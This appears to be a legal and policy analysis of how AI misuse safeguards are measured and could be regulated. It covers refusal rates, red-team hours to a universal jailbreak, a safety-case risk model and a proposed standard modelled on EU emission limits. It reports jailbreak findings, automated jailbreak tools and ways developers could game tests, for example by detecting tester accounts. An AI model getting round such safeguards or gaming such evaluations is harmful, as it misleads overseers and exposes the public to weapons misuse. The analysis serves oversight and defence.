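| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity | Anthropic, in its system card | Open for general use with these additional safeguards |
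| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Biology and cybersecurity safeguards | Anthropic, in its launch announcement | Fable open to all; Mythos only for approved organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Refusal of forbidden help with cyberattacks | OpenAI, with its own jailbreak set | 91.5% refused |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Refusal of help in evading DNA-order checks | SecureBio, with its own test | Classifiers off: 2.1%, then 100% after an update; full safeguards: 100% |
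| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Coverage and robustness, for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Google, in its safety report | Opened first to trusted cybersecurity defenders (Caixin) |

Readers cannot use the table to rank the developers because no two rows report the same measurement on the same requests. OpenAI's lower figure (91.5%, compared with Anthropic's 99%) does not show that its safeguards are weaker, because OpenAI tested against a set of jailbreaks and Anthropic against a single technique that it had just built a classifier to stop.

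### One model with several sets of safeguards

All three developers now give some users more access than the public. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos. Google has a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. OpenAI announced that it would limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers and warned that its safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

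As a result, a model no longer has a single refusal rate. In SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, a version without any biological safeguards refused nothing, while versions of the same model with full safeguards refused everything. A developer could truthfully quote a strict version's resistance to jailbreaks alongside a loose version's usefulness to scientists, and imply that one product had both. A court would have to ask which version the attacker had used.

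Tiered access also changes what a false refusal rate means. If most virologists move from Fable to Mythos, their blocked requests disappear from Fable's figures, and its false refusal rate falls even though its classifier is as strict as before. Part of that fall reflects a benefit, because the virologists now get their answers. Tiered access also lowers the burden in Hand's formula, so a developer with a good scheme for vetted users has less excuse for weak public safeguards. But students and small laboratories that cannot get approval will still have legitimate requests blocked.

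In the looser version, vetting users replaces much of the protection that classifiers provide. An attacker who steals an approved scientist's password may not need a jailbreak. Red-team hours spent on the public version do not measure this risk, so the developer would have to test its identity checks separately, as Clymer and colleagues propose.

### Obstacles to comparing developers

Different developers' results may not be comparable because they test different requests. Anthropic's red-teamers had eight questions about weapons, while OpenAI's 91.5% comes from requests about cyberattacks. Even one developer's results may not be comparable over time. Anthropic changed both the questions and the rewards partway through the tests of its four classifier versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for fixed jailbreaks separately from results for attacks that unfold over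 several messages, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

The graders also apply different rules. Cunningham and colleagues had an AI model list the points that a harmful answer to each question would contain. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many of those points as a model without safeguards did on the same question. Suppose an older model without safeguards covers 10 points and a newer one covers 18. An answer with 7 points would count as a failure for the older model's safeguards but a success for the newer model's, though it would help an attacker just as much. SecureBio counted refusals instead. In some cases GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous material in a request with something harmless and then helped with that. SecureBio warned that this help could still be useful for the dangerous version, but another grader might have counted the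 response as safe.

Testers differ in skill, time and access. In the rewarded tests of the third version of Anthropic's classifier, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside that programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had hired only the first group, the same classifier would have looked stronger. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, about 15 working days later. The EU code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time. SecureBio received the updated versions only a week before the 13 November deadline. Comparing red-team hours is therefore of little use unless the testers are similar, and converting those hours into a level of risk requires further assumptions.

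### Attempts at common tests

Testing every developer's safeguards with the same requests and the same grader would remove the first two obstacles. BELLS does this for detectors that outsiders can use, but private classifiers matter most in court. SecureBio comes closer in biology by running the same tests on models from different companies, and it has published results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 beside those for OpenAI's models. However, these tests cover only one field, and comparing models with their classifiers switched off is different from comparing what the public can use.

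MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark grades a model mainly by how often it gives unsafe answers compared with a set of reference models. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them. In October 2025 it added a draft jailbreak test, which measures how much worse a model does under attack than with plain questions. Because grades are relative to other models, the bar for a given grade could rise as the technology improves, as a state-of-the-art standard must. But a fixed set of jailbreaks becomes less useful as developers learn to block them, even if the exact prompts stay secret.

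Evaluators have also begun to agree on how to report their work. SecureBio reviewed its own assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. Such a standard can help a court judge whether an evaluator was independent and had enough access, but two evaluators could follow it and still use different requests and graders.

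## From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Even if every evaluator used the same requests and grader, a court would still have to work out what "300 hours without a universal jailbreak" means for the danger to the public. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has proposed a way to do this. It published general principles in February 2025, and three months later several of its researchers, with outside colleagues, applied them in the example safety case for a hypothetical developer.

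### Five steps and a template

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks a developer to begin by stating what its safeguards must achieve. For example, if a usage rule forbids users to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model, the matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so. A court can test the developer against this requirement, whereas the usage rule binds only the user. The developer should also name the attackers it wants to stop, since safeguards that stop a curious teenager may not stop a criminal gang.

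The second step is to list the safeguards. Some act on the conversation, some keep attackers from getting access, and some maintain the others as new jailbreaks appear. Measures against theft of the model fall outside the principles. The developer then documents evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, such as red-team results, scores on fixed sets of requests or the results of automated attacks. An outside party should gather or assess this evidence.

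The fourth step is a plan to reassess the safeguards regularly with up-to-date methods, because new jailbreaks can weaken them after release. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient and writes down its reasons. UK AISI also sees value in asking outsiders to critique this justification and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a "lightweight template" of questions based on the five steps. If two developers filled it in, a court could at least compare their answers. But the developer still makes the final decision, and the steps include no pass mark. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses the question of what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk.

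### What the testers may do

The example safety case concerns a model that could give real help with a large-scale attack if it had no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count a novice's effort as an attempt if it lasts more than two weeks. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. The team building the safeguards does not see these requests, so it cannot tune the safeguards to the test.

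Red-team testers can reword a request, split it into parts, combine pieces of several answers and start with whichever requests look easiest. They can use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on black markets, and they know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would. They submit what they extract, get a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the answer of a model without safeguards), and can then improve their submission and try again. A real attacker needs the answers in a particular order and gets no score, so the test will probably make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

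How testers are paid also affects their incentive to find jailbreaks. In the example, contractors get a wage and a bonus for doing well, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them holds shares in the company. A claimant's lawyer could ask about the same points in any developer's test, because a tester who profits from the launch has a reason not to find a jailbreak that would delay it.

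A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next daily fix for known jailbreaks. During the test, the developer therefore also applies a fix after every three fulfilled requests, because its experts judge that a novice could not use more than three answers a day. That may still be true of slow laboratory work, but it is not true of cyberattacks, for which OpenAI says meaningful help requires "dozens to hundreds" of exchanges with the model.

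The test produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the tester had fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer adds time for account bans, combines the curves and extends the result beyond the hours tested.

### From evasion time to expected harm

The next step is to estimate how many would-be attackers would put up with the delay. In the model that Clymer and colleagues use, the expected harm in a year is

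R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. Safeguards change p(t). If a novice needs r answers and can use Q of them a day, the work takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the evasion time from the red team's curve. To find the risk that the model adds, the developer calculates R for the protected model and subtracts the R for a world in which it had released no model.

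As an example with invented numbers, suppose 20 novices a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and anyone who lasts long enough to finish the work has a 5% chance of success. Each novice needs 60 answers from the model. An unprotected model gives three a day, so the work takes 20 days, and half of the novices last that long. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5 a year. If safeguards add 40 days and only a tenth of the novices last the full 60, the expected number falls to 0.1. Without any AI model, the work takes 100 days, 4% of the novices last that long, and the expected number is 0.04. The protected model therefore adds 0.06 successful attacks a year, or 60 expected deaths, compared with 460 for the unprotected model.

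The red team supplied only one of these numbers, the 40 days. Experts have to estimate the rest from capability tests and their own judgment. If a fifth of the novices, rather than a tenth, lasted 60 days, the protected model would add 160 expected deaths a year with the same safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose conservative versions of all six. One assumption is that the number of attempts each year is fixed. News of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, so a cautious developer would have to start with a higher number.

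### A threshold and a month to respond

The developer compares the added risk with a threshold, T, which it derives from its own definitions of risk levels. The example gives no figure for T. The developer does not release a model whose estimated risk is above T. It keeps testing after release, with some testers searching for months. If the estimated risk is rising towards T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

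Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. The simulated risk took three months to reach T, because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. Both figures are illustrative, and the paper calls the month arbitrary.

For a court, the deadline is more useful than the threshold. A judge can establish when a developer learned of a jailbreak and when it acted, without deciding how many expected deaths are acceptable. But a one-month deadline is safe only if attacks are slow, and Clymer and colleagues leave faster attacks as an open question. Cyberattacks may now be that fast. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, a task that UK AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders,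 and the attacker started with access to it, so real attacks would be harder. Still, someone with a jailbreak for such a model might need only days to carry out an attack.

### What 300 clean hours can prove

Suppose a red team works for 300 hours and finds no universal jailbreak. If testers succeed at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find nothing in 300 hours is e^(−300λ). That chance is 5% when λ is about 3/300, or one success per 100 hours. The result therefore rules out only rates above that, at 95% confidence. For a test of any length that finds no jailbreak, the 95% upper limit on the hourly rate is about three divided by the number of hours.

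If real attackers then spend 10,000 hours on the model, the clean result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 100 successes. To lower that upper limit to one, the red team would need 30,000 hours without a success, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. Even one success may be enough, because whoever finds a universal jailbreak can share it.

The calculation assumes that the rate is constant and that testers are as skilled as attackers, and neither is likely to be quite true. Three hundred people working one hour each put in the same 300 hours as three people working 100 hours each, but only the second group could find a jailbreak that takes six hours to develop. The limit rises to 200 successes if attackers are twice as productive as the testers, and falls if the testers are much better than the attackers or have inside information.

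Clean results are also a poor way to rank developers. If OpenAI had 300 clean hours and a competitor had 600, the upper limits would be one success per 100 hours and one per 200. Their safeguards could still be identical, and the difference might show only that the competitor had paid for more testing.

### How long experts have needed

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Every developer whose system was tested would have failed a legal standard of "no universal jailbreak", so the useful measure is how long testers took to find one.

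| Model | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model A, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | A publicly known weakness was enough (UK AISI) |
| Unnamed model B, released six months after A | Biological | Over 7 hours | Testers had to develop a new jailbreak (UK AISI) |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | Worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied (OpenAI) |
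| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | Often "within hours" | Testers succeeded in every round, with inside access (OpenAI) |

The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI, which then updated the safeguards. A configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version was better. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports a figure of about six hours for the newest ChatGPT, probably from the same test.

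The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the rise from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". UK AISI says only that these were two leading systems, not that one company made both. There is one measurement for each. If the two models were equally hard to break and success came at a constant rate, a gap this large in the second model's favour would occur in about one in 43 such pairs. UK AISI also picked this pair as an example from a larger number of tests. The improvement is probably real, because companies had added classifiers and other layers in the meantime. But if success came at a constant rate for each model, the two measurements fit any true ratio from about 1 to about 1,600, so "40-fold" is far too precise.

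The 2026 figures concern cyberattacks, so they do not continue the series. UK AISI found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology, so six hours for a cyberattack jailbreak could be progress even though it is less than seven. UK AISI does not seem to have published a newer series to settle the question. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no hours. Anthropic's September model is missing because the company kept it out of UK AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

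The differences between companies are clearer than the trend. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI's red-team lead says some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to break, while others' take about five hours. UK AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. More capable models were hardly more robust, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. A claimant could use this finding to argue that a developer with weak safeguards could have had better ones if it had spent more on them. This argument would be strongest against a large company whose smaller competitor had spent more and had better safeguards.

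FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures the attacker's cost in dollars instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models tested under identical conditions. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000. That is a good result, but the novice in the safety case may have up to $30,000 to spend.

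UK AISI broke the safeguards of the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every round that summer, often within hours. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had let UK AISI's testers read its safety monitor's reasoning and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each message. In earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI had also switched off some layers so that the testers could examine others. An expert who quoted only one result could make the model look very safe or very weak.

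### The estimate in court

An American federal judge can exclude expert testimony that rests on an unreliable method, and may consider the method's known error rate when deciding. The small number of testers is an obvious ground for challenge. If testers succeed at a constant rate, one jailbreak after six hours is consistent with an average search time of anywhere from about 1.6 to 237 hours. Defenders of the method can reply that the safety case relies on continuous testing and a public bounty, which add testers and hours over time. They can also reply that UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, but this argument is weaker once an expert has published a jailbreak, because the novice then only has to copy it.

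Small tests are better at showing that safeguards are weak than that they are strong. If one expert breaks a model in ten minutes with a publicly known method, the developer cannot object that the sample was too small, because the jailbreak existed and was easy to find. But a developer that relies on its own test that found no jailbreaks has to explain how many hours the test ran and who did it.

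The estimates of harm are even more doubtful. Clymer and colleagues call theirs "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and that a developer can choose cautious values, though too much caution would burden companies with false alarms. Courts face similar uncertainty when they weigh the chance of an accident under Hand's formula. The model is also better suited to comparing safeguards than to predicting deaths. In the invented example, the safeguards remove 87% of the added risk, and that percentage stays the same whatever the number of attempts or the deaths per attack. A court comparing two developers' safeguards against the same kind of attack would therefore need neither number, though it would still need to know how long attackers persist.

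Hours also don't measure how much harm a jailbreak allows. Anthropic is developing a scale for jailbreak severity with partners and has published an early draft. If other developers adopted such a scale, an expert could report the time it took to find a serious jailbreak separately from the time it took to find a trivial one.

A claimant may not be able to see the results. UK AISI does not name models A and B. The Star describes how its testers got a recipe for a lethal mixture from another system, which the New York Times agreed not to name for safety reasons. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on safeguards. Defenders of this secrecy argue that details would help attackers and that outside reviewers can still check the full version. A court can also examine documents in confidence. These arguments justify hiding how a jailbreak works much better than they justify hiding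 which model it broke. OpenAI published the six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 without revealing the method. Naming a weak model could direct attackers to it, which is a reason to withhold the name until the developer has had time to repair the model, but not permanently.

Automation is changing how much an expert can do in an hour of red-teaming. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built software that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. An expert who leaves such a program running may record one hour of work for a search that once took weeks. Safeguards that took six hours to break in 2026 could therefore be stronger than safeguards that took seven hours in 2025,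 even for the same type of misuse.

Red-team hours can still be used to estimate current risk when tools improve, because attackers get new tools too. In the safety case, testers may use whatever a novice could use, so the time they need should change along with the time a novice needs. But this doesn't make hours comparable from one year to the next. For that comparison, testers would have to attack the old and new models with the same tools, and report computing power and money as well as time.

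Machine hours need the same careful interpretation. OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a widely used AI chip. At an assumed price of just $1 an hour, the search would cost more than 20 times the novice's budget. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the best attack from this search no longer worked on any of the test tasks. UK AISI's experts still found other universal jailbreaks, and they expected further testing to reveal more.

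## A trial standard modelled on industrial emission limits

Red-team hours can show that one service is harder to break than another, but not how many hours the law should require. The EU faces a similar problem in setting pollution limits for factories and power stations. Officials measure what existing plants achieve, turn the results into binding limits, and revise the limits as technology improves. The same method can produce a trial standard for misuse safeguards.

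### How the EU sets an emission limit

A large industrial plant in the EU needs a permit, and its operator must apply the "best available techniques". The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines all three words. "Techniques" covers the equipment and how the operator designs, builds, maintains, runs and closes the plant. A technique is "available" if the sector could use it under economically and technically viable conditions and the operator can reasonably get access to it, even if nobody in the EU uses it yet. The "best" techniques are those that most effectively protect the environment as a whole, including human health and the climate, so polluting a river would count against a technique that cleans the air.

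Schmitz reports a consensus in German emissions law that the "state of the art" corresponds at least to the best available techniques.

A working group for each sector identifies the techniques. Its members come from governments, companies and environmental groups, and a bureau in Seville coordinates the work, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Science at the heart of EU Policy*. The group collects data from plants that already perform well and negotiates a reference document, which records any well-founded dissent. A committee of member states then votes on the document's conclusions, which become the basis for permits.

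The conclusions give a range of emissions for each type of plant. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012), the strict end of the range normally comes from the best-performing plant in the data, and the group must explain why if it leaves that plant out. A single plant anywhere in the world can be enough evidence for a technique, but the group must then check thoroughly that the rest of the sector could use it.

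*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/2326* (2021) gives a range of 65 to 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre of flue gas, averaged over a year, for large existing boilers that burn pulverised coal, and 65 to 85 for new ones. Operators can choose special burners, chemical treatment of the gas, or any other technique that protects the environment at least as well.

A permit used to be lawful if it kept a plant's emissions anywhere within the range. Since its 2024 revision, the directive has required authorities to set the strictest limit the plant can achieve, and the operator must analyse whether it could reach the strict end of the range. Member states had until July 2026 to write the revision into national law. In September the Commission opened proceedings against all 27 for delay, as Sandra M.G. reported in *Bruselas abre expediente a los 27 por retrasar las normas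 de emisiones* (2026).

Once the EU publishes new conclusions, authorities have four years to update the permits and make sure that plants comply. An authority can allow emissions above the range if the plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost of meeting it disproportionate to the environmental benefit. An operator's weak finances do not justify an exemption. The authority has to give its reasons, reassess the exemption at least every four years and make sure that the plant causes no significant pollution.

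### Slow revisions and wide ranges

The Commission's 2012 guidance allows 24 to 39 months for drawing up or revising a reference document, but revisions have typically taken longer. A 2011 table from LAI, a German working group on pollution control, shows them taking from about five years to more than six. *Seville Process*, an article by the German industry federation BDI, still gives five years as typical. The revised directive limits each exchange of information to four years and sets a target of reviewing every document every eight years.

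Plants then have up to four more years to comply. The European Environmental Bureau's *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024) puts the average time from the date of the data to compliance at 12.2 years. On that schedule, an AI limit that took effect in December 2026 would be based on data from autumn 2014, eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The bureau, a network of environmental groups, also objects to ranges whose loosest value is at least three times the strictest. The nitrogen oxide range for existing coal boilers is narrower than that, but their sulphur dioxide range runs from 10 to 130. The bureau adds that established industry associations sideline the companies with the cleanest plants. An association that represents a whole sector has reason to protect its average member. BDI supports the process but wants it to be more efficient, and points to the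 costs for small and medium-sized firms.

A court can also annul the limits for reasons unrelated to pollution. Poland had the 2017 conclusions on large combustion plants annulled in January 2021 because the EU had used the wrong voting procedure (Agence Europe's *Emissions from large combustion plants*). The court kept them in force for up to a year to protect the environment, and the Commission readopted them unchanged that November. An AI regulator should expect similar challenges, and a court that annulled a safeguard standard could likewise leave it in place while the regulator corrected the mistake.

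### Five invented services

Suppose five companies run chatbots on models that could, without safeguards, give real help with a biological weapon. Service A relies on refusal training alone, and the other four also have classifiers. The same experts attack every service with the same tools and requests, and the same definition of a universal jailbreak applies throughout. The false refusal rates cover biology questions only. All the figures are invented and assumed to be exact, although real tests with a few experts give very uncertain results.

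| Invented service | Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | False refusals | Custom: 12 hours, false refusals up to 1% | Best usable: 40 hours, false refusals up to 1% | Best at any cost: 60 hours, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| B | 10 | 0.2% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| C | 12 | 0.3% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| D | 40 | 0.4% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
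| E | 60 | 6% | Fails on false refusals | Fails on false refusals | Passes |

The rule based on industry custom requires 12 hours, the median of all five services. (Without E, the median would be 11 hours, and C would still pass.) A rule based on the best usable service requires 40 hours, because D is the strongest service that blocks no more than 1% of legitimate questions. A rule that ignored usefulness would require E's 60 hours.

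C therefore meets the first rule and fails the other two. In a lawsuit, C's expert could truthfully say that its safeguards were normal for the industry, and the claimant's expert could truthfully reply that a competitor's lasted more than three times as long. More testing would not settle the dispute, because the experts disagree about which level the law requires.

The choice of cap matters as much as the number of hours. If the cap were 0.35%, D would be excluded and C would become the best usable service, so the stricter rule would require only 12 hours. Developers could therefore in effect set the standard themselves if the legislature let them choose the cap.

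There is a reasonable case for a cap between D's rate and E's. Out of every million legitimate questions, D blocks 1,000 more than C and lasts 28 hours longer, or about 36 questions for each extra hour. E blocks 56,000 more than D and lasts 20 hours longer, or 2,800 questions for each extra hour. The step from D to E resembles the disproportionate cost that can justify an exemption in emissions law. The right cap might still be higher than 1%, because people might accept many more blocked questions to prevent an attack that could kill thousands. E might also do well at a less strict setting. If it lasted 50 hours while blocking only 1%, it would replace D as the leader, so the regulator should ask for E to be retested at a setting within the cap.

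A regulator that copied the emissions method exactly would publish a range of 10 to 40 hours, because B, C and D are the services that use classifiers and stay within the cap. The least strict value, 10 hours, is below the industry median, and B would pass even though it fails the rule based on custom. A better solution, based on the 2024 revision, would be to make 40 hours the default and let B or C show why its service cannot reach that level at a proportionate cost. It makes sense for B and C to provide this evidence because they know their own systems and costs.

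### If a new attack defeats everyone

Now suppose someone publishes a new attack that cuts the time an expert needs to break A's safeguards to half an hour, B's to one hour, C's to 1.5, D's to 2.5 and E's to 2.8. The best usable service is still D, so the stricter rule now requires 2.5 hours, and D passes even though an expert could break its safeguards in a morning.

This result is defensible if the standard is meant to decide whether a developer did its job. D has done better than every usable competitor, and punishing it for failing to do what nobody can do would not make anyone try harder. A comparative standard also adjusts as competitors change. If C repaired its service first and reached 15 hours, D would fail until it caught up.

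Comparing a company's safeguards with its competitors' does not show whether the public is safe. A biological weapon is equally dangerous whether the AI service that helped to make it had the best safeguards on the market or the worst. A purely relative rule also gives the industry no collective reason to improve, because if all five companies halved their spending on safeguards, one of them would still be the leader.

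An absolute floor would deal with both problems. Emissions law combines such a floor with a standard based on the best available techniques. If those techniques are not enough to meet an EU standard for local air or water quality, the permit must include additional measures. If a breach of the permit puts human health in immediate danger, the authority must suspend operation of the plant, or the relevant part of it, until the plant complies again.

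One objection to a floor is that any number would be partly arbitrary. Regulators can measure the air around a power station, but nobody can measure how much dangerous help chatbots give in a year. A floor of, say, 20 expert hours would rest on a very uncertain estimate of risk, and better attack tools would let an expert do more in each hour. A floor could also do harm. If the new attack forced all five services to close, students and scientists would lose them, and some users would switch to models with no safeguards. A regulator might lower the floor to avoid this, and developers who expected that would not take the floor seriously.

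The risk of closing useful services is a reason to limit the consequences of falling below the floor. The regulator could order D to stop offering the dangerous capability while leaving the rest of the service open. D would then have to give the public an older, less capable model, or restrict the new one to vetted users, until it had repaired the safeguards. Telling the model to refuse biology questions would not be enough, because the attack that defeats the existing safeguards would probably defeat that instruction too. Most people would still have a chatbot during the repairs, though its quality would be somewhat lower for a few weeks.

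On balance, a floor is justified for the few kinds of misuse that could kill many people at once. For phishing emails or petty fraud, a comparison with the best usable service is enough, because each failure does less harm and a temporary fall in protection is easier to tolerate.

### Gaming a known test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during them. An AI developer that knew which accounts belonged to testers could similarly apply a stricter classifier to those accounts alone. Testers should therefore also use ordinary accounts, under names the developer does not know and on dates it cannot predict.

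Human red-teaming is harder to game than a fixed list of jailbreaks. But if the same team used the same methods every few months, developers would learn to block those methods and little else, so some of the testers and requests should be new each time.

Developers can also exploit the definition of success. If a jailbreak counts as universal only when it works on all eight test questions, a developer can pass by making one question impossible to answer and leaving the other seven poorly protected. Reporting the hours needed to get one, four and eight answers would show this weakness.

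A factory could meet a limit on concentration by mixing its waste gas with clean air, so the emissions directive requires authorities to disregard any dilution before the gas leaves the plant. Developers can similarly make their false refusal rate look lower by reporting false refusals as a share of all requests, so the standard should measure them as a share of only the legitimate requests in the subject that the safeguard covers.

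### Small developers and secret methods

Suppose reaching 40 hours costs every developer $3 million a year in staff and testing. That is 0.3% of revenue for a developer that earns $1 billion a year, and 30% for one that earns $10 million. The running cost of classifiers has fallen sharply, but a small developer still has to build one and pay experts to attack it.

Emissions law is more lenient towards small plants. The nitrogen oxide range for existing coal plants below 100 megawatts is 100 to 270 milligrams, compared with 65 to 150 for the largest class of boilers. That leniency depends on the plant's size, not its owner's wealth, and a small plant generally emits less in total. A small AI company, however, may not be less dangerous. If its model is as capable as D's, having few customers does little to reduce the risk, because someone who wants a weapon needs only one account and will choose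 whichever service is easiest to break.

The better dividing line is what the model can do. A start-up whose model is too weak in biology to help anyone make a weapon should not have to spend $3 million protecting it. A start-up with a dangerously capable model should have to meet the full standard, though it could rent a classifier from another company or run its service through a larger provider that already has one. A regulator could also pay for the tests from a levy on revenue, so that small developers would pay only for repairs.

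D may not want to reveal how it reached 40 hours. The emissions directive does not require operators to use any specific technology, and a regulator could likewise require 40 hours without publishing D's method. To protect trade secrets, the directive also lets companies give confidential data to the Commission, which may share it with national officials who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Other members of the working group normally see only anonymised figures. With only five AI services, however, everyone in the industry could probably guess which one had lasted 40 hours.

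It is harder to decide whether C can reasonably get access to a technique that D keeps secret. If C can't, 40 hours is not "available" to it in the directive's sense. D may also want the law to adopt its score while it keeps the technique secret, because competitors would then have to spend heavily to catch up.

The emissions guidance on evidence from a single plant suggests a compromise. Independent experts would examine D's method in confidence and judge whether a competent competitor could reach a similar result using public knowledge. If so, 40 hours would become the standard after a fixed period. If the result depended on something that only D had, such as years of private data on attacks, D would have to license it on fair terms before the regulator could hold others to 40 hours. Until then, others would only have to meet the best level that public methods could reach. D should still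 have to maintain 40 hours, because it has already shown that it can.

### Models that users can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run the model. A user can then leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing. Emissions law offers little guidance here because it regulates stationary plants, each with an operator who controls it, whereas a developer loses control of a model once people have copied it.

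Suppose two downloadable models join the five services, and an expert can remove the safeguards of each in an hour. Both fail every rule in the table. They also lower the standard for the other services, because the median falls from 12 hours to 10. B now passes the rule based on custom, although its safeguards are no better than before. A regulator should therefore leave downloadable models out of the comparison between services.

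Holding downloadable models to the same number of hours would in practice ban the publication of any model capable enough to need safeguards. The argument for doing so is that a victim's injuries are no less serious when the attacker used a downloaded model. But publication lets researchers study the model, lets hospitals run it without sending patients' data to another company, and keeps customers from depending on one supplier. Banning the publication of a model with no dangerous capability would lose these benefits without making anyone safer.

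It makes more sense to test a downloadable model after removing its safeguards. Testers could spend a fixed budget on retraining it, such as the $30,000 available to the novice in the UK example safety case, and then measure how much it helps with the dangerous task. They should compare the result with what people can already do using other downloadable models and public sources. A developer could pass by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data, whereas refusal training only teaches a model to withhold what it knows. This protection is also limited, because a user can add the missing knowledge from textbooks or papers.

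The developer also cannot repair copies that other people hold. A downloadable model therefore needs a wider safety margin at release, to allow for cheaper retraining and better tools in later years. A company that uses the model to run a public chatbot controls that service and should have to meet the same standard as A to E. Nobody can apply an hours-based rule to someone who runs the model privately at home.

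### Which date counts

The floor is 20 hours. Suppose D launches in January and lasts 40 hours. On 1 March a researcher publishes the new attack, which cuts D's time to 2.5 hours. One criminal uses the attack on 3 March and another on 20 April, both before any repairs to D.

If the law judges D at release, D passes in both cases and has no legal reason to make repairs. If it judges D on the day of each crime, D fails in both cases, although it had only two days to respond in the first. A continuous duty with a 30-day grace period is more sensible, because it excuses D for 3 March but not for 20 April.

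EU data protection law already imposes a continuing duty. Schmitz points out that Article 25 of the GDPR requires organisations to take the state of the art into account both when they design their data processing and while they carry it out. The article sets no grace period, but organisations need one where a single publication can suddenly make every safeguard inadequate.

The length of the grace period should depend on how quickly an attacker could do harm, since 30 days is too long for a fast cyberattack. For fast or very serious misuse, the developer should have to restrict access within a day or two and could then use the rest of the 30 days to make a lasting repair. After a breach, emissions law similarly requires the operator to inform the authority immediately and restore compliance in the shortest possible time.

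The grace period should begin when the developer learns of the attack or when someone publishes it, whichever comes first. A slightly reworded version of the attack should not start a new period, or a developer could remain in its grace period indefinitely. The grace period would protect D only from the regulator. Someone injured on 3 March could still seek compensation under the EU's new product liability rules, which contain no such period.

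Developers need more time to comply when the standard rises because a competitor has improved. If a sixth service reached 80 hours with few false refusals, the others might have to build new classifiers, and six months would be a fairer deadline than 30 days.

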